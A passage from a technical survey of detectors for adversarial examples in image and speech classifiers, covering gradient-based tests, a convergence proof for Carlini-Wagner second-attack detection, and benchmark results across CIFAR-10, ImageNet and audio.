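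The false alarms suggest why the gain is limited. If each of the four z-score detectors wrongly rejected 10% of clean images, independently of the others, two or more would reject the same image in 5.2% of cases. The measured rate is 5.2% on MNIST but 9.8% on CIFAR-10 and 11.8% on ImageNet. On photographs, the four attacks apparently tend to move the same clean images easily.

### Replacing the attack with one gradient

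Attacks such as BIM begin by computing a gradient. Li and colleagues stop there and use the gradient itself as the measurement:

1. Classify the image and treat the predicted label as if it were correct.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss for that label with respect to the pixels.
3. Pass the gradient to a small network trained on clean and adversarial images. In principle, it only has to learn the gradient's length and a suitable threshold.

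*Lipschitz regularized Deep Neural Networks generalize and are adversarially robust* (2018) describes a version without the small network. It rejects an image if the norm of the gradient of the classifier's output exceeds a fixed threshold, chosen to give about 5% false positives. On CIFAR-10, this rule flagged 6% of clean images, 96% of PGD images and all Carlini-Wagner and Boundary Attack images.

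The result for PGD seems to contradict Li and colleagues, whose gradient detector had an AUROC of only 0.64 against targeted PGD. The results probably differ because of when the attack stopped. In the 2018 experiment, every attack changed an image only until the classifier mislabelled it. The median L2 size of the PGD changes was 0.31, slightly less than the 0.34 for Carlini-Wagner, so PGD behaved like a minimal-perturbation attack.

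*Gradient Similarity* (2018) supports this reading. In its experiments, adversarial images had longer gradients than clean images under every attack except BIM-B, the version of BIM that keeps going after the label has flipped. BIM-B images had shorter gradients than clean images, so a rule that rejects long gradients would accept them. The paper's detector therefore compares gradient directions instead of lengths and passes the similarities to a logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier.

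Two related detectors measure gradients inside the network. *GraN* (2020) computes how the loss changes with the network's weights, instead of with the pixels, and records the length of this gradient for each layer. It is designed to flag any misclassified image, including clean images that the classifier gets wrong. Under the definitions used for adversarial detection, flagging those clean images is a false alarm, though the classifier's owner may still want to reject them. *AdvCheck* (2023) uses the gradient at one chosen layer. It trains its detector on clean images and on copies misclassified because of added random noise, so the training does not depend on any particular attack.

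### What a single gradient misses

The length of a gradient depends on how steeply the score changes as well as on the distance to the boundary. The linear classifier has a steepness of 5, the length of its weight vector, but other classifiers can be steeper or flatter. An input with steepness 5 and score 3 has a gradient of length 0.24 and lies 0.6 from the boundary. An input with steepness 1 and score 1.17 has the same gradient length but lies 1.17 from the boundary. A threshold on gradient length would therefore give both inputs the same verdict, while an attack with steps of a fixed L2 size would take about twice as many steps for the second input.

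Scaling the logits causes a larger error. If every logit of the linear classifier is multiplied by 100, the boundary and all distances to it stay the same. But for an attacked input with an original score of −0.5, which lies 0.1 past the boundary, the loss gradient shrinks from 1.9 to about 10⁻¹⁹, as small as that of a clean input far from the boundary. BIM uses only the sign of each gradient component, so it would need as many steps as before, unless the computer rounded the gradient to zero.

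A full attack also recomputes the gradient after every step, so it can change direction if the boundary curves or another class turns out to be closer. A single gradient describes the classifier only near the image, so a detector that relies on one has to assume that the classifier behaves the same way further out.

Li and colleagues deal with the weakness against fixed-budget attacks by adding a second network that looks directly at the pixels. It does not measure a reaction at all and instead learns to recognise the noise that the first attack leaves behind. These are the AUROCs on a subset of ImageNet with 20 classes:

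| First attack | Gradient only | Pixels only | Combined |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| FGSM | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| PGD, untargeted | 0.88 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| PGD, targeted | 0.71 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| DeepFool | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| Carlini-Wagner, untargeted | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.98 |

The pixel network detects attacks perfectly where the gradient is weakest, but does no better than guessing where the gradient is strongest. Li and colleagues explain that FGSM and PGD change the pixels enough for a network to detect, while the other attacks change them too little.

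To combine the two, they follow whichever network is more certain. They measure uncertainty by entropy, which for a probability p that the image is clean is

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

If the gradient network gives an image a 60% chance of being clean, its entropy is 0.97, close to the maximum of 1. If the pixel network gives the same image a 2% chance, its entropy is 0.14. The detector uses the pixel network's verdict because its entropy is lower, and rejects the image. This works only if a network that cannot recognise an attack also has high entropy on it. The table suggests this was usually the case, since the combined score stays within 0.01 of the better network's score in every row.

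### Comparing the directions of several gradients

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2021), in *Beating Attackers At Their Own Games*, use very short attack steps but measure their direction instead of their size. They expect a clean image to respond in much the same way as a slightly altered copy of itself and as similar clean images of the same class. An adversarial image has the label of one class and the content of another, so its response should be less consistent. The procedure is:

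1. Classify the incoming image and list its four most probable classes.
2. Make a copy with random changes to at most three pixels.
3. From a collection of clean images, pick the one that has the same predicted label and is closest to the incoming image in the network's internal representation.
4. For each of the four classes, apply one tiny FGSM step to all three images and record the direction in which the network's late-layer outputs move.
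5. Compare these directions in pairs: incoming image with altered copy, incoming image with clean neighbour, and altered copy with clean neighbour.
6. Pass all the similarities to a random forest, a classifier that combines the votes of many decision trees (here 30).

FGSM takes only one step, but it can serve as the second attack here because the detector uses the direction of that step, which differs from image to image, rather than the number of steps.

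Wu and colleagues tested the detector on two CIFAR-10 networks and two ImageNet networks. The attacks included ADef, which slightly bends the image instead of changing individual brightness values. The average AUROC was 0.979 on CIFAR-10 and 0.986 on ImageNet, with training and testing on the same attack:

| First attack | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | GoogLeNet, CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50, ImageNet | DenseNet-121, ImageNet |
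|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| FGSM | 0.996 | 0.980 | 0.999 | 0.995 |
| PGD | 0.997 | 0.985 | 0.999 | 0.995 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 0.964 | 0.982 | 0.997 | 0.910 |
| Boundary Attack | 0.996 | 0.966 | 0.998 | 0.981 |
| ADef | 0.947 | 0.972 | 0.999 | 0.991 |

PGD often evades tests of gradient length, but it is among the easiest attacks to detect here, while Carlini-Wagner has the lowest score in the table. Distance from the boundary therefore cannot be the main signal. An image deep inside the wrong class can have a short gradient that still points in a different direction from the gradients of its clean neighbours.

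Wu and colleagues tested a simpler detector that adds random noise once and measures how far the network's internal outputs move. On ResNet-50, its AUROC was between 0.50 and 0.69, depending on the attack, while the direction-based detector's never fell below 0.997. Using five altered copies instead of one raised the direction-based detector's AUROC against FGSM on CIFAR-10 only from 0.996 to 0.997.

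Using several classes helped more. Against FGSM on CIFAR-10, the AUROC was 0.941 with only the most probable class and 0.998 with four classes. With four classes and three images, the method takes twelve FGSM steps, and the defender must also keep a collection of clean images to search for neighbours.

The direction-based detector also lacks A2D's simple decision rule. A2D flags an input when the second attack takes unusually few iterations, and clean images alone are enough to set the threshold. The direction-based detector produces a list of angles, and its random forest needs adversarial examples to learn which combinations are suspicious.

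## Can it be proved that a second attack exposes minimal-perturbation attacks?

The detectors described so far are supported by a geometric argument and measurements, and for the Carlini-Wagner attack there is also a proof. Rottmann and colleagues outlined it in 2020, filled in the details in a revised preprint, and published the fullest version in the *Journal of Optimization Theory and Applications* in 2023. Their detector runs a second Carlini-Wagner attack on every incoming image, measures the size of the change that flips the label, and rejects the image if it is below a threshold. They proved that the detector's AUROC tends to 1 as the attacker runs more iterations of the first attack.

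### Where the first attack comes to rest

An attacker wants the smallest change that flips the label. But a label either flips or it doesn't, which gives a gradient method nothing to follow, so Carlini and Wagner replaced this condition with a penalty. In the form that Rottmann and colleagues analyse, the attack starts at the clean image x₀ and minimises

F(x) = ‖x − x₀‖₂² + A · f(x), where f(x) = max( Z(x)ₜ − max{Z(x)ᵢ : i ≠ t}, 0 ).

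Here t is the original label and A is the weight of the penalty, which Carlini and Wagner call c. The penalty f is the amount by which the original label's score exceeds the highest score of any other label. It is zero on and beyond the decision boundary, which corresponds to a confidence margin of zero.

Once the image has crossed the boundary, only the distance term is left. Its gradient, 2(x − x₀), is zero only at x₀, which still has the original label. The attack therefore cannot stop inside the wrong class, because every step there moves the image back towards x₀. On the original side, the penalty pushes the image towards the boundary. If A is large enough, this push is stronger than the pull of the distance term, so the attack cannot stop there either, and a successful attack can settle only on the boundary.

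The linear classifier from the earlier sections shows the balance. Its clean input has a score of 10 and lies 2 from the boundary. If the attack has moved the input by u straight towards the boundary, then

F = u² + A · max(10 − 5u, 0).

Before the boundary at u = 2, the slope is 2u − 5A. With A = 0.4, the slope reaches zero at u = 1, so the attack stops halfway and fails. With A = 1, the slope stays negative until the boundary and then jumps to +4, so the attack moves back and forth across the boundary until its steps become negligible. The attack settles at the boundary for any A above 0.8.

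In a real network, the boundary bends. The proof covers networks built from ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with zero. Such a network divides the space of images into a finite number of flat-sided regions, and the logits are linear functions of the pixels within each region, so the boundary consists of flat pieces. If the attack ends in the middle of a piece, the line back to x₀ is perpendicular to that piece, as in the linear example. Another piece may be closer to x₀, but the proof requires only that the attack end somewhere on the boundary.

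Rottmann and colleagues derive 2√n/c as a sufficient value for A. Here n is the number of pixel values, √n is the greatest possible distance between two images, and c is now the length of the smallest gradient of f in any region that touches the boundary.

The attack also has to settle at one point instead of drifting along the boundary. Rottmann and colleagues prove that the points where it could settle are isolated if the gradients of the regions meeting there are linearly independent. An existing convergence theorem then applies if the step sizes shrink to zero, their sum is infinite and the sum of their squares is finite. The infinite sum allows the attack to travel as far as necessary, and the finite sum of squares makes the back-and-forth movement die out.

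### Why the second attack stays close

Suppose the attacker stops after k iterations at an image xₖ in the wrong class, less than ε from the point p where the attack would eventually have settled. The second attack starts at xₖ and minimises

‖x − xₖ‖₂² + B · f₂(x),

where f₂ is the lead of the wrong label over its strongest rival. It stops as soon as the label changes. According to the central theorem, a suitably tuned second attack never leaves the ball of radius 3ε around p.

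The proof considers an image x in the outer shell of this ball, between 2ε and 3ε from p, where the label has not yet changed. Both terms then pull x inwards:

- The distance term pulls x towards xₖ. Since xₖ is within ε of p, the directions from x to xₖ and from x to p are similar. Rottmann and colleagues show that the cosine of the angle between them is at least 1/6.
- The penalty also pulls x towards p. It is positive at x, zero at p and linear in between, so it must fall along the way.

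A short enough step therefore brings x closer to p. If x is within 2ε of p, a single step covers less than ε and cannot leave the ball.

Rottmann and colleagues set B = 8ε/c and require a step size below 1/(16(1 + C/c)²), where c and C are now the smallest and largest gradient lengths of f₂ in the regions that touch the boundary. With a lower bound of 1/6 on the cosine, their inequalities justify a step size only a third as large. The published limit still holds, because the cosine bound can be tightened. From an image at least 2ε from p, the direction to any point within ε of p is at most 30 degrees from the direction to p.

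For the linear classifier, suppose the first attack stopped 0.01 past the boundary, and take ε = 0.02. Both gradient lengths are 5, so B is 0.032 and the step size must be below 1/64. With a step size just under this limit, the second attack has moved the input a total of about 0.0025, 0.0049, 0.0073 and 0.0095 after each of its first four steps. It crosses the boundary on the fifth, at about 0.012. The clean input has to move by at least 2 to cross it.

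In general, xₖ lies within ε of p and the second attack ends within 3ε of p, so the second change is smaller than 4ε. Because ε can be any number above the distance from xₖ to p, Rottmann and colleagues choose a value below twice that distance. The second change is then at most eight times the distance from xₖ to p, so it shrinks to zero as the first attack converges.

### From one image to the AUROC

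For this detector, the AUROC is the probability that a random attacked image needs a smaller second change than a random clean one:

AUROC = ∫ Fₖ(τ) dP(τ).

Fₖ(τ) is the share of attacked images that need a second change of at most τ, and P is the distribution of the changes that clean images need. As k grows, the changes for attacked images shrink to zero, so Fₖ(τ) approaches 1 for every positive τ. A clean image almost never lies exactly on the boundary, so it needs a positive change. The integral therefore tends to 1.

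A threshold low enough that only 1% of clean images fall below it illustrates the same argument. With enough iterations of the first attack, 99% of attacked images will fall below it. A random attacked image and a random clean image are then on the correct sides of the threshold with probability 0.99 × 0.99, so the AUROC is at least 0.98. The same reasoning works for 0.1% or any smaller share.

This argument requires only that clean images do not lie exactly on the boundary, even if many are close to it. The AUROC can therefore still tend to 1 for a poor classifier with many clean images near the boundary, but the attacker may need to run far more iterations before it gets close to 1. At a fixed threshold, more iterations raise the share of attacked images that the detector catches but do not change the false positive rate, which depends only on clean images.

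### Why a better attack is easier to detect

Attackers normally benefit from a more thorough search because it makes the change to the image smaller. Here it also leaves the image closer to the boundary, which makes the image easier to detect. In the linear example, an attacker who ends 0.01 past the boundary has moved the input by 2.01. Further iterations might reduce this to 2.001. They would barely help the attacker, because the change to the input would shrink by less than 0.5%, but they would cut the distance the second attack has to cover by 90%.

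This explains why Carlini-Wagner, long regarded as one of the hardest attacks to defend against, is one of the easiest to detect with a second attack. An obvious countermeasure is to stop the attack early or aim for a positive confidence margin, but either makes the change to the image larger. Rottmann and colleagues note that less efficient attacks may be easier for other detectors to find. They do not claim that their own detector cannot be bypassed.

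The second attack has to be efficient too. If it overshoots, it overestimates the distance to the boundary, and an attacked image may look clean.

### What the assumptions exclude

The theorem applies only under these conditions:

- The attack measures changes by their L2 size. Rottmann and colleagues leave the L0 and L∞ versions of Carlini-Wagner to future work.
- The network is piecewise linear, as ReLU networks with convolutions and max pooling are. This excludes networks with smooth activation functions, such as the sigmoid.
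- The confidence margin is zero. With a positive margin, the first attack settles beyond the boundary, so the second change no longer shrinks to zero.
- The penalty is large enough and the first attack succeeds. This excludes attacks that get stuck before the boundary.
- The step sizes shrink in the prescribed way, which excludes constant steps.
- The number of iterations grows without limit. The theorem gives no rate of convergence, so it does not predict an AUROC for an attacker who stops after 1,000 iterations.

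The proof also requires technical conditions on the regions. For example, f₂ must not have a zero gradient near p, and the edge between two regions must not coincide with the decision boundary. Rottmann and colleagues argue, but do not prove, that networks trained by gradient descent almost always meet these conditions, since an exact coincidence among learned weights is very unlikely.

The Carlini-Wagner attack used in practice also differs from the one in the theorem. Carlini and Wagner mostly use Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each pixel. Instead of clipping pixels to the permitted range, they optimise a different variable that cannot produce a value outside it. These differences may matter little, because they found that plain gradient descent, gradient descent with momentum and Adam all produced adversarial examples of the same quality. They search for the smallest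 penalty weight that works, while the theorem requires a large one. In their MNIST test, the attack rarely succeeded with a weight below 0.1, while weights above 1 always worked but produced larger changes. They explain that a large weight makes the early steps too greedy, a problem that disappears only in the theorem's limit of infinitely many shrinking steps.

Saving an attacked image in an ordinary file also limits how close it can get to the boundary, however long the attack runs. Such files store each pixel value as one of 256 levels, so Carlini and Wagner round the result of their attack and adjust single pixels if rounding makes the attack fail. If the rounding errors are random, they shift the image by about 0.001 towards or away from the boundary.

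Tuning the second attack is a more serious difficulty for a defender. The penalty weight B depends on ε, which depends on where the first attack would have settled. The defender doesn't know this point, or even whether there was a first attack. The theorem guarantees that suitable settings exist, but a real detector has to use the same settings for every image, and these may not be suitable.

The journal version gives a more careful proof of convergence, including for attacks that push some pixels to pure black or pure white, but it does not extend the result to positive confidence margins. Its theory and two-dimensional experiment use a margin of zero, and its conclusion lists the effect of a margin as future work. Rottmann and colleagues expect the trace left by the attack to remain noticeable, but they give neither a proof nor a measurement.

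The theorem doesn't cover other attacks. DeepFool and the Boundary Attack also end close to the decision boundary, so a second attack could plausibly detect them for the same reason, but someone would have to prove convergence for each. The argument doesn't apply to fixed-budget attacks such as FGSM and PGD.

### An experiment that meets the assumptions

Rottmann and colleagues first tested the theorem on a problem small enough for them to check the theorem's conditions. The inputs were points in a square, and the two classes formed interlocking crescents. They trained a classifier with a single hidden layer of eight ReLU neurons on 2,000 points, and it labelled 93.33% of 300 test points correctly.

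Eight such neurons divide the square along at most eight lines into at most 37 regions. Rottmann and colleagues located the regions and the decision boundary by evaluating the classifier on a grid with a spacing of about 0.0001. They could then see where each attack was heading, calculate ε for each point, and set B and the step size as the theorem requires.

They ran the second attack on 150 clean points and on 150 other points that they had already attacked. Both attacks ran for up to 2,048 iterations, but the second one stopped as soon as the label changed. They found that:

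- With enough iterations of the first attack, the AUROC reached 1.
- Whenever the first attack had ended within ε of its resting point, the second attack ended within 3ε of it. This held even for points where the ball extended into regions that the theorem does not allow.
- The first attack was still getting closer to the boundary after 2,048 iterations, so detection was already perfect before the attack had converged.

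This confirms that the mechanism works as the proof describes. It is a less realistic test of a detector, because the experimenters tuned the second attack using information about the first.

### CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

Nobody could check the theorem's conditions this way on photographs, because finding the resting points would take far too much computation. Rottmann and colleagues therefore dropped the individual tuning, gave every image the same initial settings, and searched for the penalty weight automatically. In a first test on CIFAR-10, with up to 1,024 iterations of each attack, the AUROC again rose with the number of iterations of the first attack.

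They then used Carlini and Wagner's code and pre-trained networks, with default settings and 1,000 iterations for both attacks. The code includes L0, L2 and L∞ attacks, so they could also test cases where the attacker and the defender minimise different measures. Every first and second attack changed the label, and the second attack usually restored the original one.

The table gives the AUROC in per cent. Rows show the first attack and columns the second:

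| First attack | Second L0, CIFAR-10 | Second L0, ImageNet | Second L2, CIFAR-10 | Second L2, ImageNet | Second L∞, CIFAR-10 | Second L∞, ImageNet |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| L0 | 91.86% | 98.73% | 99.62% | 99.30% | 99.64% | 99.73% |
| L2 | 91.25% | 95.82% | 99.13% | 96.04% | 99.17% | 96.75% |
| L∞ | 89.23% | 96.31% | 96.81% | 94.55% | 96.29% | 95.61% |

The original papers arrange the results for each dataset in a grid but label its axes differently. The 2020 preprint by Rottmann and colleagues puts the first attack in the rows, while the revised preprint labels the rows as the second attack. The unrounded ImageNet values in the 2020 preprint support its own labels. With 500 clean and 500 attacked images, there are 250,000 pairs, and only a tie between two images can produce half a pair. Half pairs appear only in the L0 column, which is consistent with the columns being the second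 attack, because L0 sizes are whole numbers and often tie. The values on the diagonal, where both attacks use the same measure, are the same under either labelling.

The combination closest to the theorem uses L2 for both attacks, and the detector ranks 99.13% of pairs correctly on CIFAR-10 and 96.04% on ImageNet. The share ranked wrongly is more than four times as high on ImageNet (3.96% against 0.87%), though Rottmann and colleagues call the loss minor. The difference is consistent with the theorem, since 1,000 iterations may leave an attack on a large image further from its limit, but the experiment doesn't show whether this is the reason.

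The defender doesn't need to know which measure the attacker used. On CIFAR-10, an L2 attack scores 96.81% at detecting L∞ attacks, and an L∞ attack scores 99.17% at detecting L2 attacks. One explanation is that the L∞ size of a change is never larger than its L2 size, and the L2 size is at most √n times the L∞ size, where n is the number of input values. An image that comes arbitrarily close to the boundary by one measure therefore does so by the other too. But √n is about 55 for CIFAR-10 and 518 for the ImageNet network, so an image can be very close by one measure and only moderately close by the other.

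L0 is the weakest second attack on CIFAR-10, with results between 89.23% and 91.86%. Rottmann and colleagues suggest that its steps are too coarse, because it changes a few pixels by large amounts. On ImageNet, L0 does about as well as the others. Rottmann and colleagues recommend L2 as the second attack, partly because it needed the least computation, but L∞ has a higher AUROC than L2 against all three first attacks on ImageNet and two of the three on CIFAR-10.

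For CIFAR-10, they also report results at the threshold with the highest accuracy, using the same measure for both attacks:

| Both attacks | Attacked images caught | False positives | Accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| L0 | 94.5% | 15.2% | 89.6% |
| L2 | 96.1% | 3.8% | 96.1% |
| L∞ | 98.2% | 16.0% | 91.1% |

The L0 and L2 rows come from 5,000 clean and 5,000 attacked images, and the L∞ row from 1,000 of each. The L∞ detector has an AUROC above 96% but rejects about one clean image in six at this threshold. Both preprints report only 16 false positives and 56 missed attacks among 10,000 images. These counts do not match their tables, where the L2 detector makes about 190 errors of each kind, although the accuracy of 96.1% does match.

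For comparison, Rottmann and colleagues list an accuracy of 97.9% for *Detection by Attack* on the same dataset and type of attack, and 91.6% for a statistical test based on random noise. *Detection by Attack* used a much stronger classifier, so the ranking is weak evidence of which detector is better.

Rottmann and colleagues also tested a targeted first attack on CIFAR-10. The theorem covers this case because the second attack stays close to the boundary whichever wrong class the attacker chose. The AUROC rose from 99.12% to 99.40%, which they attribute to targeted attacks having to change the clean image more. But a deployed detector cannot measure that first change, so this explains the improvement only if they also used targeted attacks to measure the clean images.

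### A guarantee that needs no limit

A different guarantee is possible if the second attack is exact, meaning it always finds the smallest change that flips the label. In *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, Marro and Lombardi (2023) analyse such a defence, called Counter-Attack, which rejects every input whose label can be flipped by a change of size ε or less.

No attack with a budget of ε can get past this defence. Suppose an attacker flips the label of a clean image x by changing it into x′, at a distance of at most ε. Reversing that change flips the label back and also moves the image by at most ε. The exact second attack will find this change or a smaller one, so the defence rejects x′. The argument holds for any classifier and any first attack, including FGSM, PGD and attacks designed with the defence in mind, however confidently the classifier labels x′. However,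 the defence also rejects every clean image within ε of the boundary.

The obstacle is computational. Marro and Lombardi prove that deciding whether a label-flipping change of a given size exists is NP-complete for ReLU networks, so no known algorithm solves every case in a reasonable time. They show that an attack on such a network can encode 3SAT, a standard hard problem about logical formulas. An attacker with a budget larger than ε faces an even harder problem in the worst case, because the attacker must find an input with the wrong label for which every input within ε has that same wrong label.

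A practical attack can prove that the decision boundary is close to an input by finding a small change that flips the label, but failing to find one doesn't prove that the boundary is far away. *Understanding the geometry of deep learning with decision boundary volume* therefore uses attacks only to get upper bounds on the distance to the boundary, and it uses FGSM because it is fast.

How loose such bounds are depends on the attacks. Marro and Lombardi ran seven practical attacks on small MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks and compared the best result for each image with the exact distance. These best results overestimated the distance by 2.04% to 4.65% on average, and the error was predictable enough that a defender could partly correct for it. For networks of this size, a pool of practical attacks comes close to the exact defence, but without its guarantee for any single image.

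## Does the method recognise attacks it was not built for?

Marro and Lombardi's exact defence would stop any first attack within its budget, but it is impractical for large networks. Practical detectors have no such guarantee, and the defender cannot know which attacks the detector will face. Drenkow, Fendley and Burlina (2022), in *Attack Agnostic Detection of Adversarial Examples via Random Subspace Analysis*, therefore treat detection as an open-set problem, where new kinds of input can appear after training. They warn that a detector trained to separate clean images from a fixed list of attacks will be biased towards those attacks.

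Researchers use the word "generalisation" for three different tests:

- In a clean-only test, the defender sets the threshold with clean images alone, so every first attack is unseen.
- In a cross-attack test, the defender trains the detector on one attack and tests it on another.
- In a new-kind test, the first attack works differently from those the designer had in mind. It may see only the predicted label, put a visible patch on the image, or use a generative model to produce the change.

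Passing one of these tests is weak evidence that a detector will pass the others. A detector whose threshold was set using only clean inputs may still miss adversarial examples that lie far from the decision boundary, and a cross-attack test is easy to pass if both attacks are variants of PGD.

### Thresholds set on clean images

A2D's z-score rule passes the clean-only test for most attacks. Zhao and colleagues set the threshold with 1,000 clean images, and on ImageNet the combined detector caught between 96.4% and 100% of the images from each of four attacks. The result is not quite independent, because they had chosen the second attacks by trying them on FGSM, BIM, JSMA and Carlini-Wagner images. They did not use DeepFool to make that choice, and the detector caught 98.5% of DeepFool images on CIFAR-10, 99.4% on ImageNet and all of them on MNIST.

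A2D's nearest-neighbour results do not show whether the method recognises unfamiliar attacks, because each detector was tested on the same attacks it was trained on. The same is true of Wu and colleagues' direction-based detector, which recognised ADef, an attack that bends the image, after training on ADef images.

There is less evidence on new kinds of attack. On MNIST, Zhao and colleagues tested an attacker who cannot see inside the classifier and instead runs FGSM on a stand-in network. The z-score detector caught 98.7% of these images, but the attack is still FGSM, and MNIST is the easiest of the three collections. They left this attack out on CIFAR-10 because the team whose test images they used had failed to train a good stand-in. Rottmann and colleagues showed that the attacker and the defender can use different distance measures, but all their attacks were versions of Carlini-Wagner.

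DeepFool's result fits the geometric argument, since a minimal-perturbation attack ends next to the decision boundary even if the defender has never seen the attack. Fixed-budget attacks are less predictable, and on CIFAR-10 the same detector caught only 70.8% of FGSM images.

An attack's name is a poor predictor of how detectable it is. On ImageNet, the detector caught 97.2% of FGSM images and 96.4% of Carlini-Wagner images. This FGSM attack took only a very short L2 step, so its images could not end far past the decision boundary.

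### A second attack that continues the first

Zhou and Patel (2022), in *On Trace of PGD-like Adversarial Attacks*, look for a signal that gets stronger as the first attack makes larger changes. They start from the claim by Goodfellow and colleagues that attacks exploit nearly linear behaviour, and conjecture that a network behaves more linearly around an attacked image than around a clean one. If a network is linear in some region, its gradients are the same throughout that region. Zhou and Patel therefore measure how much the gradients change along the path of a second attack:

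1. Find the class that the classifier considers least probable, and treat it as the true label. PGD-like attacks push the true label's score down so far that it often ends up last.
2. Run six steps of BIM to make that label even less probable. Each step changes a pixel by up to 2 brightness levels out of 255, and the total budget is 8 levels.
3. Compute the gradient of each class's logit at the input and after every step, which gives seven gradients per class.
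4. Compare the seven gradients in pairs by cosine similarity, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. Keep the class whose gradients are most similar on average.
5. Fit the formula A · exp(−|i − j|/σ) to these similarities, where i and j are the positions of two points on the path.
6. Pass A and σ to a support vector machine, which labels the image clean or attacked.

A larger σ means that the similarity fades more slowly with distance along the path. With A = 1 and σ = 2, for example, the similarity is 0.61 between neighbouring gradients and only 0.05 between those at the two end points. With σ = 20, these values are 0.95 and 0.74. PGD-like attacks raise σ and lower A.

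A2D's second attack often moves an adversarial image back across the boundary, while Zhou and Patel's continues in the direction of the first attack. A clean image has no earlier attack to continue, and the gradients vary more along the path than they do for an adversarial image. This difference depends on the network's curvature, so the linear classifier from the earlier sections would not produce it.

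Zhou and Patel trained one support vector machine for each of four budgets, using 50 clean images and BIM versions of the same images. They then tested the detectors on BIM and four other attacks. PGD and AutoAttack have appeared before, MIM is BIM with momentum, and APGD is a version of PGD that adapts its step size. These are cross-attack tests, but between close relatives. The table gives the share of attacked images that they caught when the defender knew the budget, with false positive rates between 0.2% and 2%:

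| First attack | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10, budget 8/255 | Budget 16/255 | ResNet-152, ImageNet, budget 8/255 | Budget 16/255 | Swin Transformer, ImageNet, budget 8/255 | Budget 16/255 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| BIM | 32.3% | 79.2% | 20.5% | 91.6% | 77.3% | 97.9% |
| PGD | 33.0% | 81.2% | 18.8% | 85.9% | 72.7% | 98.4% |
| MIM | 37.5% | 84.5% | 4.7% | 81.2% | 63.3% | 93.8% |
| APGD | 36.9% | 78.8% | 11.3% | 61.7% | 32.6% | 65.0% |
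| AutoAttack | 37.3% | 78.4% | 10.7% | 61.5% | 31.6% | 68.4% |

On CIFAR-10, a detector trained on BIM detects the other attacks as well as it detects BIM. On the ImageNet networks, detection is about 30 percentage points lower for APGD or AutoAttack than for BIM at the largest budget.

Detection depends more on the attack's budget than on which attack is used. With a budget of 2 levels, the detectors caught nothing on either ResNet and at most 4.1% of images on the Swin Transformer. That budget still reduced ResNet-152's accuracy to zero, so an attacker who prefers small changes would escape detection without trying to. If the defender doesn't know the budget, an alarm from any of the four detectors counts as a detection. Averaged over all budgets and the four attacks that differ from BIM, this rule catches roughly 32% of images on CIFAR-10, 23% on ResNet-152 and 38% on the Swin Transformer.

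The architecture also makes a large difference. The Swin Transformer is built on attention, unlike the convolutional LeNet, GoogLeNet and ResNet models in A2D's tests. Zhou and Patel attribute its higher detection rates to how quickly an attack makes it behave linearly. Since the ResNet-152 result did not hold for the Swin Transformer, the Swin result may not hold for other transformers.

### Why this detector is confined to PGD-like attacks

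The second attack can only continue the first if the two resemble each other. Zhou and Patel list five conditions and varied the attacks to check them. The detection rates below are for an unknown budget, where BIM itself scores 30.9% on ResNet-18, 30.6% on ResNet-152 and 49.1% on the Swin Transformer:

- The first attack must take many steps. For one-step FGSM, the rates were 3.4%, 18.6% and 27.1%.
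- It must use the gradients of the classifier under attack. Two attacks that borrow gradients from another network and two that estimate them from the classifier's scores gave rates between 1.6% and 8.2%.
- Both attacks must use the same distance measure. The detector caught 49.9% of images from an L2 version of BIM on CIFAR-10, but only 3.5% and 1.0% on the ImageNet networks.
- Both must use the same loss. With a different loss in the first attack, the rates fell to 2.1%, 18.9% and 27.5%.
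- The second attack must use a label related to the true one. The least probable class gave a clear signal, a random class a moderate one, and the most probable class the weakest.

The detector flagged between 0.8% and 2.5% of the images produced by Carlini-Wagner and two other minimal-perturbation attacks, FAB and FMN. Its false positive rate was between 1.5% and 2.0%, so it flagged these images about as often as clean ones. It therefore fails on the attacks that A2D catches best. A defender could run both detectors, but a fixed-budget attack with a small budget might still produce an image that gets past them, if the image is too far from the decision boundary for A2D to detect and too close to the clean image for the other detector.

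Zhou and Patel present this narrowness as a way to identify the type of attack. On a test set with 14 groups of attacked images, the detector correctly classified the attack as PGD-like or not in 74.2% of cases on ResNet-18, 70.2% on ResNet-152 and 74.7% on the Swin Transformer. Nine of the 14 groups were not PGD-like, so always answering "not PGD-like" would have been right in 64.3% of cases.

A detector that doesn't use a second attack sometimes did better under the same conditions. It describes an image by 18 statistics that usually follow regular patterns in natural photographs. On ResNet-152, with equally few training images and a slightly higher false positive rate, it caught more adversarial images than the gradient method for all five PGD-like attacks. For BIM, it caught 41.6%, while the gradient method caught 30.6%. However, it caught almost no adversarial images on CIFAR-10.

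The gradient method also works poorly on a classifier hardened by training on adversarial examples. Such a classifier is already very linear around clean images, and Zhou and Patel found clean and adversarial images almost impossible to separate on a hardened ResNet-50.

### From images to speech

Worzyk and colleagues tested whether the idea works outside image recognition, using the speech recogniser DeepSpeech and recordings of ten short commands, such as "left" and "stop". The attacker and the defender each used one of two attacks, an audio version of Carlini-Wagner or a black-box attack by Alzantot and colleagues.

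After the second attack, they measured how much the recording had changed in six ways. Three measurements came from the raw audio and three from its Mel-frequency cepstral coefficients, numbers that describe the frequencies most important to human hearing. A decision tree then used these measurements to classify each recording as clean or adversarial. These are its results:

| First attack | Second attack | Clean recordings accepted | Adversarial recordings caught |
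|---|---|---:|---:|
| Alzantot | Alzantot | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| Alzantot | Carlini-Wagner | 99.9% | 97.7% |
| Carlini-Wagner | Alzantot | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| Carlini-Wagner | Carlini-Wagner | 94.2% | 100.0% |

The defender can use a different algorithm from the attacker, and the black-box attack was the better second attack in both cases. But these results don't show how the method handles unseen attacks, because each row's decision tree was trained and tested on the same pair of attacks.

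The data may also have made the task easier than it would be in practice. Worzyk and colleagues made 81,000 doubly attacked recordings from 4,500 adversarial ones, 18 from each, and split them at random into training and test sets. The decision tree had therefore almost certainly trained on other versions of recordings in the test set.

### Backdoored and mislabelled images

Zhao and colleagues extended A2D to two other kinds of abnormal image in the journal version of their work. In a backdoor attack, the attacker tampers with the classifier's training so that any image with a trigger, such as a small printed square, gets a label the attacker chose. The trigger has to override everything else in the image, so the label should be unusually hard to change. Backdoored MNIST images had CLEVER scores about twice as high as clean ones, which supports this.

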